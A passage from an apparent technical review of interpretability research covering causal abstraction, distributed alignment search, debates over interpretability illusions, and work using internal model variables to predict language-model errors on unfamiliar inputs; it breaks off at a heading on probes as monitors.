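- The agent knows what has changed, and does well after every mixture of local changes. A local change alters a variable without reference to the others, such as forcing a door to be unlocked.

In almost all such environments, a perfect agent's policies are enough to identify every causal relation among the variables that affect its objective, directly or indirectly. The color of the doors is not one of these variables if it affects neither the locks nor the cost. An imperfect agent's policies identify the relations only approximately, and may not be enough to identify weak ones at all. If the agent in the example can fall short of the best result by up to 0.02, its daytime switch at q = 1/2 shows only that p is between 0.46 and 0.54.

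The first assumption excludes the maze and Sokoban agents, whose moves change their surroundings, although Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do cover sequences of actions. Their agent sees the full state of a finite environment with fixed rules, in which it can get from any state to any other. It can pursue many different goals, each with up to n subgoals in order, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability P of every transition between states, with an error of at most

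√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 if n is 51 and 0.053 if n is 201. Agents that succeed at longer tasks must therefore have more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, even if the policy is optimal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that can't see everything. These results don't cover the Sokoban agent, which has only one goal.

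Both proofs use only the agent's choices, so they can't show where in a network the information is. An agent could satisfy the assumptions by looking up every action in a table, even if no part of the table held the probability that a door is locked. In Dreamer, the relation between night and locked doors might be in the simulator's update, in the actor's weights, or in both, and the recovered model would be the same. Richens and colleagues note that they prove the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

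They also object to using edits to establish that an agent has a world model. They argue that expecting behavior to change consistently after an edit assumes that the agent adapts to interventions, which already requires a causal model. This is a fair warning against assuming the conclusion, but an experiment can still show that behavior does not change as expected. When Hazineh and colleagues edited the board represented inside a one-layer Othello network, its moves did not change to match the edited board.

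## A price comparison task: matching a language model to an explicit causal model

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed one feature and checked whether the output changed. Causal abstraction instead tests a complete account of how a network reaches its output. Researchers write the account as a small causal model, make corresponding changes in the causal model and the network, and check whether the two outputs agree.

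In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it a price and told it to say yes if the price was between two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. Alpaca answered correctly 85 percent of the time when the bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart.

### Two comparisons and an answer

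One causal model of the task has two intermediate variables:

- L is 1 if the price is above the lower bound, and 0 otherwise.
- U is 1 if the price is below the upper bound, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer is yes if L and U are both 1.

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, called the base and the source. It gives one variable in the base the value it has in the source.

| | Bounds | Price | L | U | Answer |
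|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.00 to 6.00 | 7.00 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Source | 1.00 to 5.00 | 3.00 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Base with the source's U | 2.00 to 6.00 | 7.00 | 1 | 1 | yes |

In the causal model, copying U changes the answer to yes, although 7.00 is outside both ranges. Researchers do the same in Alpaca with activation patching, copying the part of the activations that supposedly holds U from the source run into the base run. If Alpaca uses U as the causal model describes, its output should change to yes.

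The model would also output yes if the copied activations held the source's final answer instead of U. A second base with a price of 1.00 and bounds of 2.00 and 6.00 can distinguish these cases. Its L is 0 and its U is already 1, so copying U should leave the answer at no, while copying the source's answer would change it to yes.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. An intervention that makes the predicted output more likely, but doesn't make the network choose it, is scored as a failure.

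Wu and colleagues compared four causal models. The first had both L and U, while the second had only L and checked the upper bound in the final step. The third computed the midpoint of the bounds and checked whether the price was within half the range's width of it. The fourth stored both bounds as a single variable and compared the price with them at the end. All four solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's ordinary answers can't distinguish them, but interventions can. In the example, copying the source's bounds would give no, because 7.00 is not between 1.00 and 5.00. Copying the source's midpoint would also give no, because 7.00 is 4.00 away from it and half the base's range is 2.00.

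### Learning where a variable is stored

To copy U, researchers have to find it, and it may not have neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two inputs, x1 and x2, which are each 0 or 1. A small network should output "true" only if both are 1. It stores them after a rotation of 20 degrees,

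h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2,

and outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying x1 in the causal model gives "true". But copying h1 in the network gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The causal model seems to be wrong. If researchers first undo the rotation, then copy the first number and rotate back, the network outputs "true", as predicted.

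Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to copy. Let r be a vector of activations, and let the rows of a matrix Q be perpendicular directions of length 1. Then QᵀQ·r is the part of r that lies along those directions, and the intervention is

r_new = (I − QᵀQ)·r_base + QᵀQ·r_source,

where I is the identity matrix. The network keeps the base's activations except along the rows of Q, where it gets the source's.

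For example, if Q = (1, 1)/√2, multiplying by QᵀQ replaces both numbers in a vector with their average. The base (1, 3) has an average of 2, so subtracting (2, 2) leaves (−1, 1). The source (5, 1) has an average of 3, so it contributes (3, 3). The sum is (2, 4), which has the source's average and the base's difference between the two numbers.

To learn Q, researchers start from a guess and train it on many pairs of inputs. For each pair, the causal model gives the answer that should follow the intervention, and gradient descent adjusts Q, but not the network's weights, to make that answer more probable. Wu and colleagues used a version that also learns how many directions each variable needs.

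Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A causal model with one variable for each pair reached an IIA of 100 percent. The best match they found by searching groups of neurons without rotations reached 60 percent. A causal model that stored only the first object scored near chance.

A subspace can have a perfect IIA and still be mislabeled. In a second experiment, a version of BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But Geiger and colleagues could split that subspace into two parts, one for each word, with an IIA of 98 percent, so BERT had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them.

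### What Alpaca computes

Wu and colleagues ran a separate search for each causal model, in seven layers and at each token from the start of the price onward. The table gives the best IIA they found anywhere, along with the approximate IIA for random directions.

| Causal model | Best IIA | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound comparison only | 90% | 50% |
| Both comparisons | 86% | 50% |
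| Midpoint | 70% | 60% |
| Bounds as one variable | 72% | 60% |

The two causal models with boundary comparisons matched Alpaca about as well as its 85 percent accuracy would allow. IIA can be slightly higher than accuracy because an intervention sometimes corrects a mistake. The midpoint and stored-bounds models scored less than halfway from their baseline to Alpaca's accuracy. The lower-bound model also checks the upper bound in its final step, so its high score does not mean that Alpaca ignores the upper bound.

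The comparisons were easiest to find around layer 10, one or two tokens after the price, and they appeared again at the last token before the answer. Where the search succeeded, each variable took up 5 to 10 percent of the dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400 of 4,096.

These are the best results from many locations and three attempts at each, so some could be due to chance. The transfer tests are more convincing. Wu and colleagues learned directions for L using only the bounds 5.49 and 8.49, then applied them to prompts with the bounds 2.51 and 5.51. IIA was 94 percent with the original bounds and 95 percent with the new ones. For both comparisons together, IIA was 83 percent whether they put irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. With the new answer words, the match was worse in the last few layers at the final token, probably because those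 layers were already preparing the output word.

On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered incorrectly, the best IIA was still 71 percent. This suggests that the same variables are involved when Alpaca makes mistakes. Researchers have since used variables like these to predict errors.

### Running the search on an untrained network

DAS trains Q to produce the predicted answers, so it could succeed by exploiting a network's random structure. Wu and colleagues tested this on a network of Alpaca's design with random weights, which can't do the task. The best IIA was 69 percent, close to the 66 percent from always giving the most common answer. They also found directions that made the network favor the words "dog" and "give". However, the IIA of the directions they had found for the price task fell to zero on every transfer test.

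Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not improve on chance in small random networks, but could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. A large language model gives DAS a much larger space to search, so a high IIA on the training prompts alone is weak evidence that the language model matches the causal model.

### Activating a dormant pathway

A more specific objection is that copying along a direction may create a causal connection that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units, with values

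(h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x),

and its output is 2·h2 + h3. The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying h3 changes the output to 5, as it should. But copying along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which does not include h3, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5, because the difference in h1 changes h2 from 0 to 2. This works for every pair of inputs, so the direction has an IIA of 100 percent, although neither of its two units contributes to the output in a normal run.

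Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2-small. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The feed-forward step in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. Makelov's team used DAS to find one direction for the signal inside that feed-forward step and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

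For each direction, they removed the part that doesn't affect the next computation and tested the rest. For the residual stream, they considered only effects on three important later heads. The table shows how much each patch reduced the log odds of the correct name over the wrong one. A 100 percent reduction means the two names are about equally likely on average.

| What they patched | Fall in log odds | Answers changed |
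|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward step | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The feed-forward direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole feed-forward step slightly helped the model give the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to be common in feed-forward steps because these steps have so many disconnected directions. In GPT-2-small, each step turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the directions have no effect on its output. The researchers found an effective direction even after replacing the step's weights with random ones.

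### The reply

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical argument and a mathematical one against calling these directions illusions.

The reply's practical argument is that DAS, judged by IIA, had not given a misleading result. The feed-forward direction changed only 4.2 percent of answers, which the reply counts as a failure to find anything. When the experiment was repeated for the reply, IIA was again about 4 percent in the feed-forward step and 70 percent in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts the log odds by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The chess network raised the same distinction between influencing an output and determining it. By the standard of decision relevance, the reply is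 right about this direction.

Makelov and colleagues got much larger effects in a test on facts, where patching a feed-forward step made a larger version of GPT-2 place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But they had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The reply points out that such a direction only needs to carry the source's answer and would probably not work for other facts.

The mathematical argument uses the three-unit network, whose output depends only on 2·h2 + h3, so the connected part of any direction points along (0, 2, 1). For h3, the unit that carries the signal, the connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 seems to be an illusion too.

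This depends on using the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define patches with directions of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length restores the output to 5. But the connected part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 points the same way, so rescaling it also gives 5. The check therefore doesn't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this network.

Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in such a small example, because rotating the three units swaps the two directions. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as a feed-forward step and the residual stream. Their argument therefore depends mainly on the GPT-2 experiments, which support patching the whole component as well as the direction, and being suspicious if only the direction has an effect.

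### What happens without straight lines

DAS copies along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Researchers could convert the activations into new coordinates with any invertible function, swap one coordinate, and convert back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this function can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network. They make five assumptions:

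1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Because every input has its own activations, a flexible enough function can identify the input, calculate the variable's value and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the function can convert the result into activations that produce the required answer. The calculation then happens in the researchers' function instead of the network, a problem that flexible probes share.

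Unlike the theorem, the experiments included networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks as their functions. On the task with two pairs of objects, they reached an IIA of over 80 percent in a network with random weights. They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using a causal model with one variable for the order of the names. IIA was nearly perfect in untrained models of every size, from 31 to 410 million parameters.

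The largest of these models began to learn the task only around training step 3,000. IIA was nearly perfect throughout training with the most complex function, but with a linear one it rose roughly in step with the model's performance. The complex functions also hid differences between layers. On the object task, linear functions matched the network much better in its first layer than in its third, while nonlinear ones worked almost equally well in all three.

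### The case for linear maps

One reply is to require that a match generalize. When Sutter and colleagues tested their functions on names that had not appeared in training, IIA was low. The theorem proves that a perfect match exists, but not that anyone could learn one from limited data and apply it to new inputs. Still, the functions worked on new sentences with familiar names, even in untrained models, so the test inputs have to differ systematically from the training inputs, as they did in the Alpaca study.

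Another reply is to allow only linear maps, which the theorem does not cover. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the design of transformers justifies this restriction, because attention heads move information with linear operations and the output stage also computes its scores with a linear operation. They prove that a feature read through such an operation must lie in the same linear subspace in every context.

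They also trained a transformer to do division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual linear output stage. It reached about 95 percent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations got only about 20 percent right. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded. This suggests that a linear output stage encourages linear features. But the proof covers only features that can be read linearly, so it doesn't rule out important features that only the nonlinear feed-forward steps can use.

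Past findings also favor linear maps. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store some variables nonlinearly. Othello-GPT's representation of the board seemed nonlinear until researchers relabeled the discs "mine" and "yours". However, researchers who search only with linear methods are unlikely to find exceptions.

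Restricting the map doesn't remove every false match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can combine a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output. In English, the verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, but not on its gender. Suppose an unused activation g is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". Another activation, n, is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the network writes "are" if n is positive and "is" otherwise. For "the man", (g, n) is (−3, −1), and for "the woman" it is (3, −1). Copying the component along (1, 1)/√2 from "the woman" to "the man" gives (0, 2), so the network writes "the man are", and gender appears to control the verb.

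Unlike the dormant unit in the earlier example, n is active in every sentence, so checking for a dormant pathway would not reveal the mistake. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found false matches of this kind in real language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a high IIA is necessary but not sufficient for a claim about a network's variables.

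The Alpaca result is partly protected against this because, when U is 0, the answer should stay no whatever value of L researchers copy in. A direction that simply pushed Alpaca toward yes would fail in those cases, so IIA measured on them alone would be stronger evidence than the overall figure.

### Transformers that solve mazes

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested something close to a causal variable in maze-solving networks. They trained transformers on text that lists which neighboring squares are connected, followed by a start and a target. The network then writes the path one square at a time. Of the two networks they studied, Stan solved 96.6 percent of mazes and Terry solved 94.3 percent.

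In both networks, attention heads in the first layer gather the two squares of each connection at the semicolon that follows it. Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after this layer and found features for individual connections. Terry had a single feature for each connection, while Stan combined a connection-specific feature with a general one for semicolons. Stan's combination may explain why earlier attempts to edit such networks with probe directions had failed, since a probe's direction would have changed both features at once.

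The researchers then switched each connection's feature on or off in 200 examples, setting it to the highest value they had observed or to zero. This could make the network write a path that fitted the edited maze instead of the one in the text. Switching features on worked better than switching them off, perhaps partly because the mazes have no loops. Removing a connection on the correct path therefore leaves no route to the target, and it is unclear what the network should write.

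The networks could also handle mazes with more connections than any in training, but only if the researchers added the extra connections by switching on features. The networks failed when the extra connections were listed in the text. The part of the network that finds a path therefore seems to generalize further than the part that reads the maze, a difference that tests on text alone could not have shown.

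This is good evidence that the connections are decision-relevant, but it is not a full test of causal abstraction. A full test would require stating how the path follows from the connections, taking each connection's value from another maze, and counting how often the network produced exactly the predicted path.

### What a test on an agent needs

To apply causal abstraction to an agent, researchers have to state a causal model of its decision. For the mouse that sometimes ignored its cheese, the decision at a fork might have three variables:

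- C is the first step toward the cheese.
- R is the first step toward the top-right corner.
- G is 1 if the mouse goes for the cheese and 0 if it goes for the corner.
- The action is C if G is 1, and R if G is 0.

One simpler causal model would always choose C, and another would always choose R. In the training mazes, C and R are nearly always the same, so all three models predict nearly the same actions. To tell the models apart, researchers would need forks where C and R differ.

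They would also need pairs of mazes that differ in only one variable. To test C, they could move the cheese to a different branch while keeping the path to the corner the same. To test G, they would need two mazes with the same C and R in which the mouse makes different choices. These pairs are harder to find because moving the cheese farther from the corner makes the mouse less likely to go for it, but may also change which way the cheese lies. In the price task, researchers can choose the price and both bounds freely, so suitable pairs are easy to generate.

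The causal model must also give the value of every variable in every maze. L and U follow from simple arithmetic, but nobody has an exact rule for G, and even the best formula based on distances sometimes predicted the wrong choice. If researchers set G with that formula, some of their predicted actions would be wrong even if the mouse's network had exactly these three variables, and the IIA would be too low. They could instead set G from what the mouse did in each maze. But then a direction that held only the mouse's next move could pass many of the tests, so they would also need pairs in which the source mouse moves one way to get the cheese and the base mouse should move another way to get it.

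## Predicting a language model's errors on unfamiliar inputs

Most of the studies so far identified a feature on ordinary inputs and did not test whether it helps predict behavior on unfamiliar ones. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features that affect a language model's answers predict its mistakes on such inputs better than features that can be decoded from the model but do not affect its answers.

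They gave the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks:

- The price task asks whether a price lies between two bounds.
- The names task gives sentences like the one about Mary and John and asks who receives something.
- The city task asks which country a city is in.
- The multiple-choice task uses MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects.
- The Harry Potter task asks which book a passage comes from, after telling the model not to answer questions about Harry Potter. The model is correct if it doesn't reveal the source.

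For each task, the researchers studied Llama on ordinary prompts and then changed the prompts in two ways. They chose changes that made Llama less accurate but left the method for finding the right answer the same.

| Task | Usual accuracy | Changes, with accuracy afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 96% | New currency symbol (91%), typos (80%) |
| Names | 98% | Chinese names (83%), reworded question (71%) |
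| City | 90% | Labels in another language (86%), examples all from one country (78%) |
| Multiple choice | 65% | Options called "Alfa" and "Bravo" (60%), an extra misleading option (55%) |
| Harry Potter | 97% | Longer passages (96%), reworded question (92%) |

Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The measure was AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

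### Two ways to use a causal variable

Huang and colleagues first used DAS to find the activations that hold a variable from a causal model of each task. In the names task, the variable is whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence.

The first method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether this variable accounts for the model's answer. Suppose the test sentence mentions Mary and then John, and Llama answers "Mary".

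1. Take another input that Llama answers correctly, with the names Alice and Bob.
2. Copy the position variable from the test run into this run.
3. Check whether Llama now gives the first name, "Alice".
4. Repeat with other inputs. The score is the share that give the expected answer.

Averaging over many inputs estimates how reliably the variable produces the answer regardless of the rest of the prompt,

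P(Y|V) = E_B[P(Y|V, B)],

where V is the variable, Y is the answer, and B is everything else in the activations. Another version of the method uses the probability of the expected words instead of counting matches. The price task has two variables, one for each bound, so the researchers checked them separately. Llama seemed to take a shortcut here: if the price failed the lower-bound check, it answered no without checking the upper bound.

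If Llama had answered "John" while the variable still indicated the first name, the copies would produce "Alice" where "Bob" was expected, and the score would be close to zero. But if the variable clearly indicated the wrong position and Llama followed it, the copies would produce "Bob" as expected, and the score would be high even though Llama's answer was wrong, just as the stiff door sets h1 to 1 although it is unlocked. Huang and colleagues also allow taking the expected value from the test input instead of Llama's answer, which would catch this error. But in the names task, anyone who can work out the position from the input already knows the right answer.

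The second method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to distinguish the variable's values. The score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. If it gives "first" 97 percent and "second" 3 percent, the score is 0.97. Value probing takes much less compute than counterfactual simulation, which reruns the model many times for each test input.

Huang and colleagues compared both new methods with confidence scores, which are based on the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, and with ordinary linear probes trained to predict whether the answer is right. Unlike the new methods, these probes need examples of wrong answers for training.

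### How the predictions held up

The table shows one change for each task, with AUC-ROC on ordinary prompts and then on changed ones. The ordinary probe reads the last token of the prompt. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, each figure comes from the best-performing version.

| Change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price: new currency | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
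| Names: Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| City: one country | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.603 → 0.652 | 0.924 → 0.931 |
| Multiple choice: misleading option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.798 → 0.774 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: reworded | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.774 → 0.649 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

The probe was the best of these methods on ordinary price prompts, but it was not much better than chance after the currency symbol was changed. Counterfactual simulation's score fell by only 0.05 after the same change. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and its average score was 13.84 percent higher than that of earlier methods.

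Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence grew with the size of the shift. When the examples in the city task were all from Vietnam, which barely affected Llama's accuracy, confidence scored 0.933 and counterfactual simulation 0.932. When they were all from Suriname, which hurt accuracy most, confidence fell to 0.739 and counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

Counterfactual simulation differs from an ordinary probe both in which activations it uses and in what it does with them, so these comparisons vary two things at once. We can isolate the first difference with the ordinary probes that Huang and colleagues trained on the activations holding the causal variable. In the multiple-choice and Harry Potter tasks, those activations are at the last token, which the other ordinary probes also use, so there is nothing to compare. On the other six changes, moving the probe to the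 causal variable raised its score by 0.11 on average. In the price and city tasks, the two probes had been equally accurate on ordinary prompts, so those results could not have shown which was more robust.

This supports the view that decision-relevant features predict errors better on unfamiliar inputs, but the choice of activations explains only part of the gain. After the currency change, the probe on the causal variable scored only 0.693, so most of the gain came from the copying procedure. When the names question was reworded, a probe on background activations, which should be irrelevant to the answer, scored 0.749, compared with 0.665 for the probe on the causal variable.

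### What the method requires

Counterfactual simulation requires someone to propose a causal model of the task, though a partial one can be enough. For MMLU, the causal model covers only how Llama selects an option, not how it works out the answer to a question about law or algebra. Llama probably makes many of its mistakes when working out the answer, which would explain why the method did slightly worse than confidence on ordinary questions and only slightly better with the misleading option.

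The balanced test sets also make errors look easier to find than they would be in use. Suppose a monitor flags 80 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones. In a balanced set, 80 percent of the flagged answers are wrong. With the new currency symbol, Llama is right 91 percent of the time, so only about 28 percent of the flagged answers would be wrong.

The method also predicts only whether an answer is correct, and does not predict what the model will do when it is wrong. For the mouse in the maze, a low score might indicate that the mouse's next move does not depend on the cheese, but it would not show that the mouse is heading for the corner.

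### When the model has the right information and doesn't use it

Value probing was less reliable than counterfactual simulation, perhaps because a variable can have a clear value that the model fails to use. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) studied errors of this kind in 16 language models. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, then added 64 random tokens and a question about one noun.

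On questions a model got wrong, a linear probe still identified the right one of eight action words about 32 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. The probe's output tended to change when the researchers asked about a different noun, so it was not just detecting which words were present.

Comparing the probe's reading with the model's answer helped detect errors, but the probe's confidence alone did no better than the model's own confidence. Ravulapalli and colleagues used the probe's confidence as the score when the two agreed and made it negative when they disagreed, which raised AUC-ROC by 0.079 over the model's confidence. In six models, they also tested a probe, without retraining it, on prompts with new words, new distracting text or a different amount of distracting text. Its average advantage was 0.100. A simpler measure, how spread out the model's answer probabilities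 are, did nearly as well on the original prompts, and the difference could be due to chance.

Like the probe's confidence, value probing measures only how clear the internal value is. Counterfactual simulation also checks that value against the model's answer.

The unused information could still affect the answer. When Ravulapalli and colleagues steered eight models toward the answer the probe had decoded, accuracy rose in all of them, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Steering in random directions of the same length corrected far fewer errors. In a separate test on four smaller models, with the layer fixed in advance, steering toward the decoded answer corrected at most 19 percent of errors. Even steering toward the correct answer fixed only 13 to 38 percent, so the choice of layer partly explains the low correction rate.

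### Why a causal feature can fail to predict errors

Huang and colleagues found that features with higher IIA generally predicted errors better, except when IIA was close to 1. Some features in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly. They attribute this to the model computing these features easily whether or not its final answer is right.

For example, suppose the feature h1 correctly records whether each door is locked, but errors in a later layer sometimes lead the agent to make the wrong decision about using the key. Changing h1 usually changes the action, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is high. But h1 is equally clear at doors where the agent succeeds and doors where it fails, so it doesn't help predict which doors the agent will fail at. To predict errors, a feature has to affect the answer and also differ when the answer is wrong.

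In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied both methods to programming and found a stronger version of this problem. Two models wrote programs and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each was correct. The researchers used DAS to find a six-dimensional subspace that controls this verdict, then tried to predict whether the verdict was right. They trained the predictors on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on that language and the others.

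| Model | Method | Same language | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Ordinary probe | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Value probing | 0.713 | 0.646 |
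| gpt-oss-20b | Counterfactual simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 |

In Qwen3-Coder, as in Huang and colleagues' study, the causal methods predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than the ordinary probe did. Random six-dimensional subspaces scored only 0.48 to 0.61 on other languages, so the small number of dimensions doesn't explain the result. In gpt-oss, neither causal method significantly outperformed the best alternative.

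The layers of gpt-oss where distributed alignment search (DAS) worked best were nearly useless for predicting errors. In those layers, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 0.91 to 0.95, but value probing scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on other languages. It scored 0.56 to 0.68 in earlier layers, where IIA was 0.54 to 0.64. One plausible reason is that the later subspaces encode the model's final yes-or-no answer, which is just as clear when it is wrong. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a subspace by how well it predicts errors on held-out data.

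The successful result in Qwen3-Coder is also narrow. Among programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods scored about 0.62 on other languages. The causal methods led mainly because they identified problems on which the model often misjudges programs, rather than the particular programs it misjudges. When Campos and colleagues trained on competition problems and tested on practical library tasks, every trained method for Qwen3-Coder fell slightly below chance.

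### Is confidence more robust?

Confidence scores hardly changed between languages in Campos and colleagues' study, but often fell in Huang and colleagues'. Campos and colleagues changed the language used to train the predictors, which has little effect on confidence because confidence requires almost no training. Huang and colleagues changed the prompts themselves, which can make the model's own probabilities less reliable.

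The same distinction matters in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), for which Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes to predict the quality of language models' answers. They kept the test questions fixed and trained the probes on data that differed increasingly from those questions. Their score is 1 for the best possible ranking of the answers and 0 for a random one.

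For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 when trained on the dataset it was tested on, 0.46 when trained on a range of other datasets, and 0.32 when trained on a single dataset from a different task. The probability of the answer scored 0.57 in all three cases, and only one method that used a probe beat it off-distribution, by 0.02. For long answers, the probability was useless, with a score of −0.01.

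Some design choices mattered much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Moving the same probe from the middle to the top of the network lowered its score from 0.63 to 0.54 on familiar data, but from 0.46 to 0.26 when it was trained on a range of other datasets. Stacey and colleagues did not test causal features, but their results show that comparing a causal method with a single ordinary probe can exaggerate the method's advantage, because a better-designed probe may be much more robust.

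### Predicting which rule a network follows

Features that a network doesn't use can also predict its behavior. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A network could classify all the training data correctly by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses were equal or that the parentheses were properly nested. The two rules give different answers for the string ")(", which has one of each parenthesis but is not properly nested.

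Some networks had attention heads that tracked, at each point in a string, whether there had been more closing parentheses than opening ones. Networks that showed such a head on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings like ")(". The researchers could therefore predict what a network would answer on an unfamiliar input, not only whether it would be correct.

They then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. In networks with one type of tracking head, this weakened the nesting rule, as expected. In networks with another type, it strengthened the rule, so those heads predicted the rule-following behavior even though they weakened it. On ordinary strings, the same ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percent on average, and its effect was only weakly related to its effect on unfamiliar strings. An ablation on ordinary inputs could therefore miss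 a component that matters on unfamiliar ones.

Huang and colleagues predicted which inputs one model would get wrong, while the parentheses study compared many networks and found an internal sign of what each had learned, so the two results don't conflict. To find that sign, the researchers needed hundreds of networks whose behavior on unfamiliar strings they could measure, which is rarely possible for a large language model. Other work uses circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a task. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) found that how consistently a model uses the same circuit across inputs can predict aspects of how it generalizes. *Inside-Out* uses circuits in image networks to choose between models and monitor them without labeled data.

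### Ordinary probes as cheap monitors

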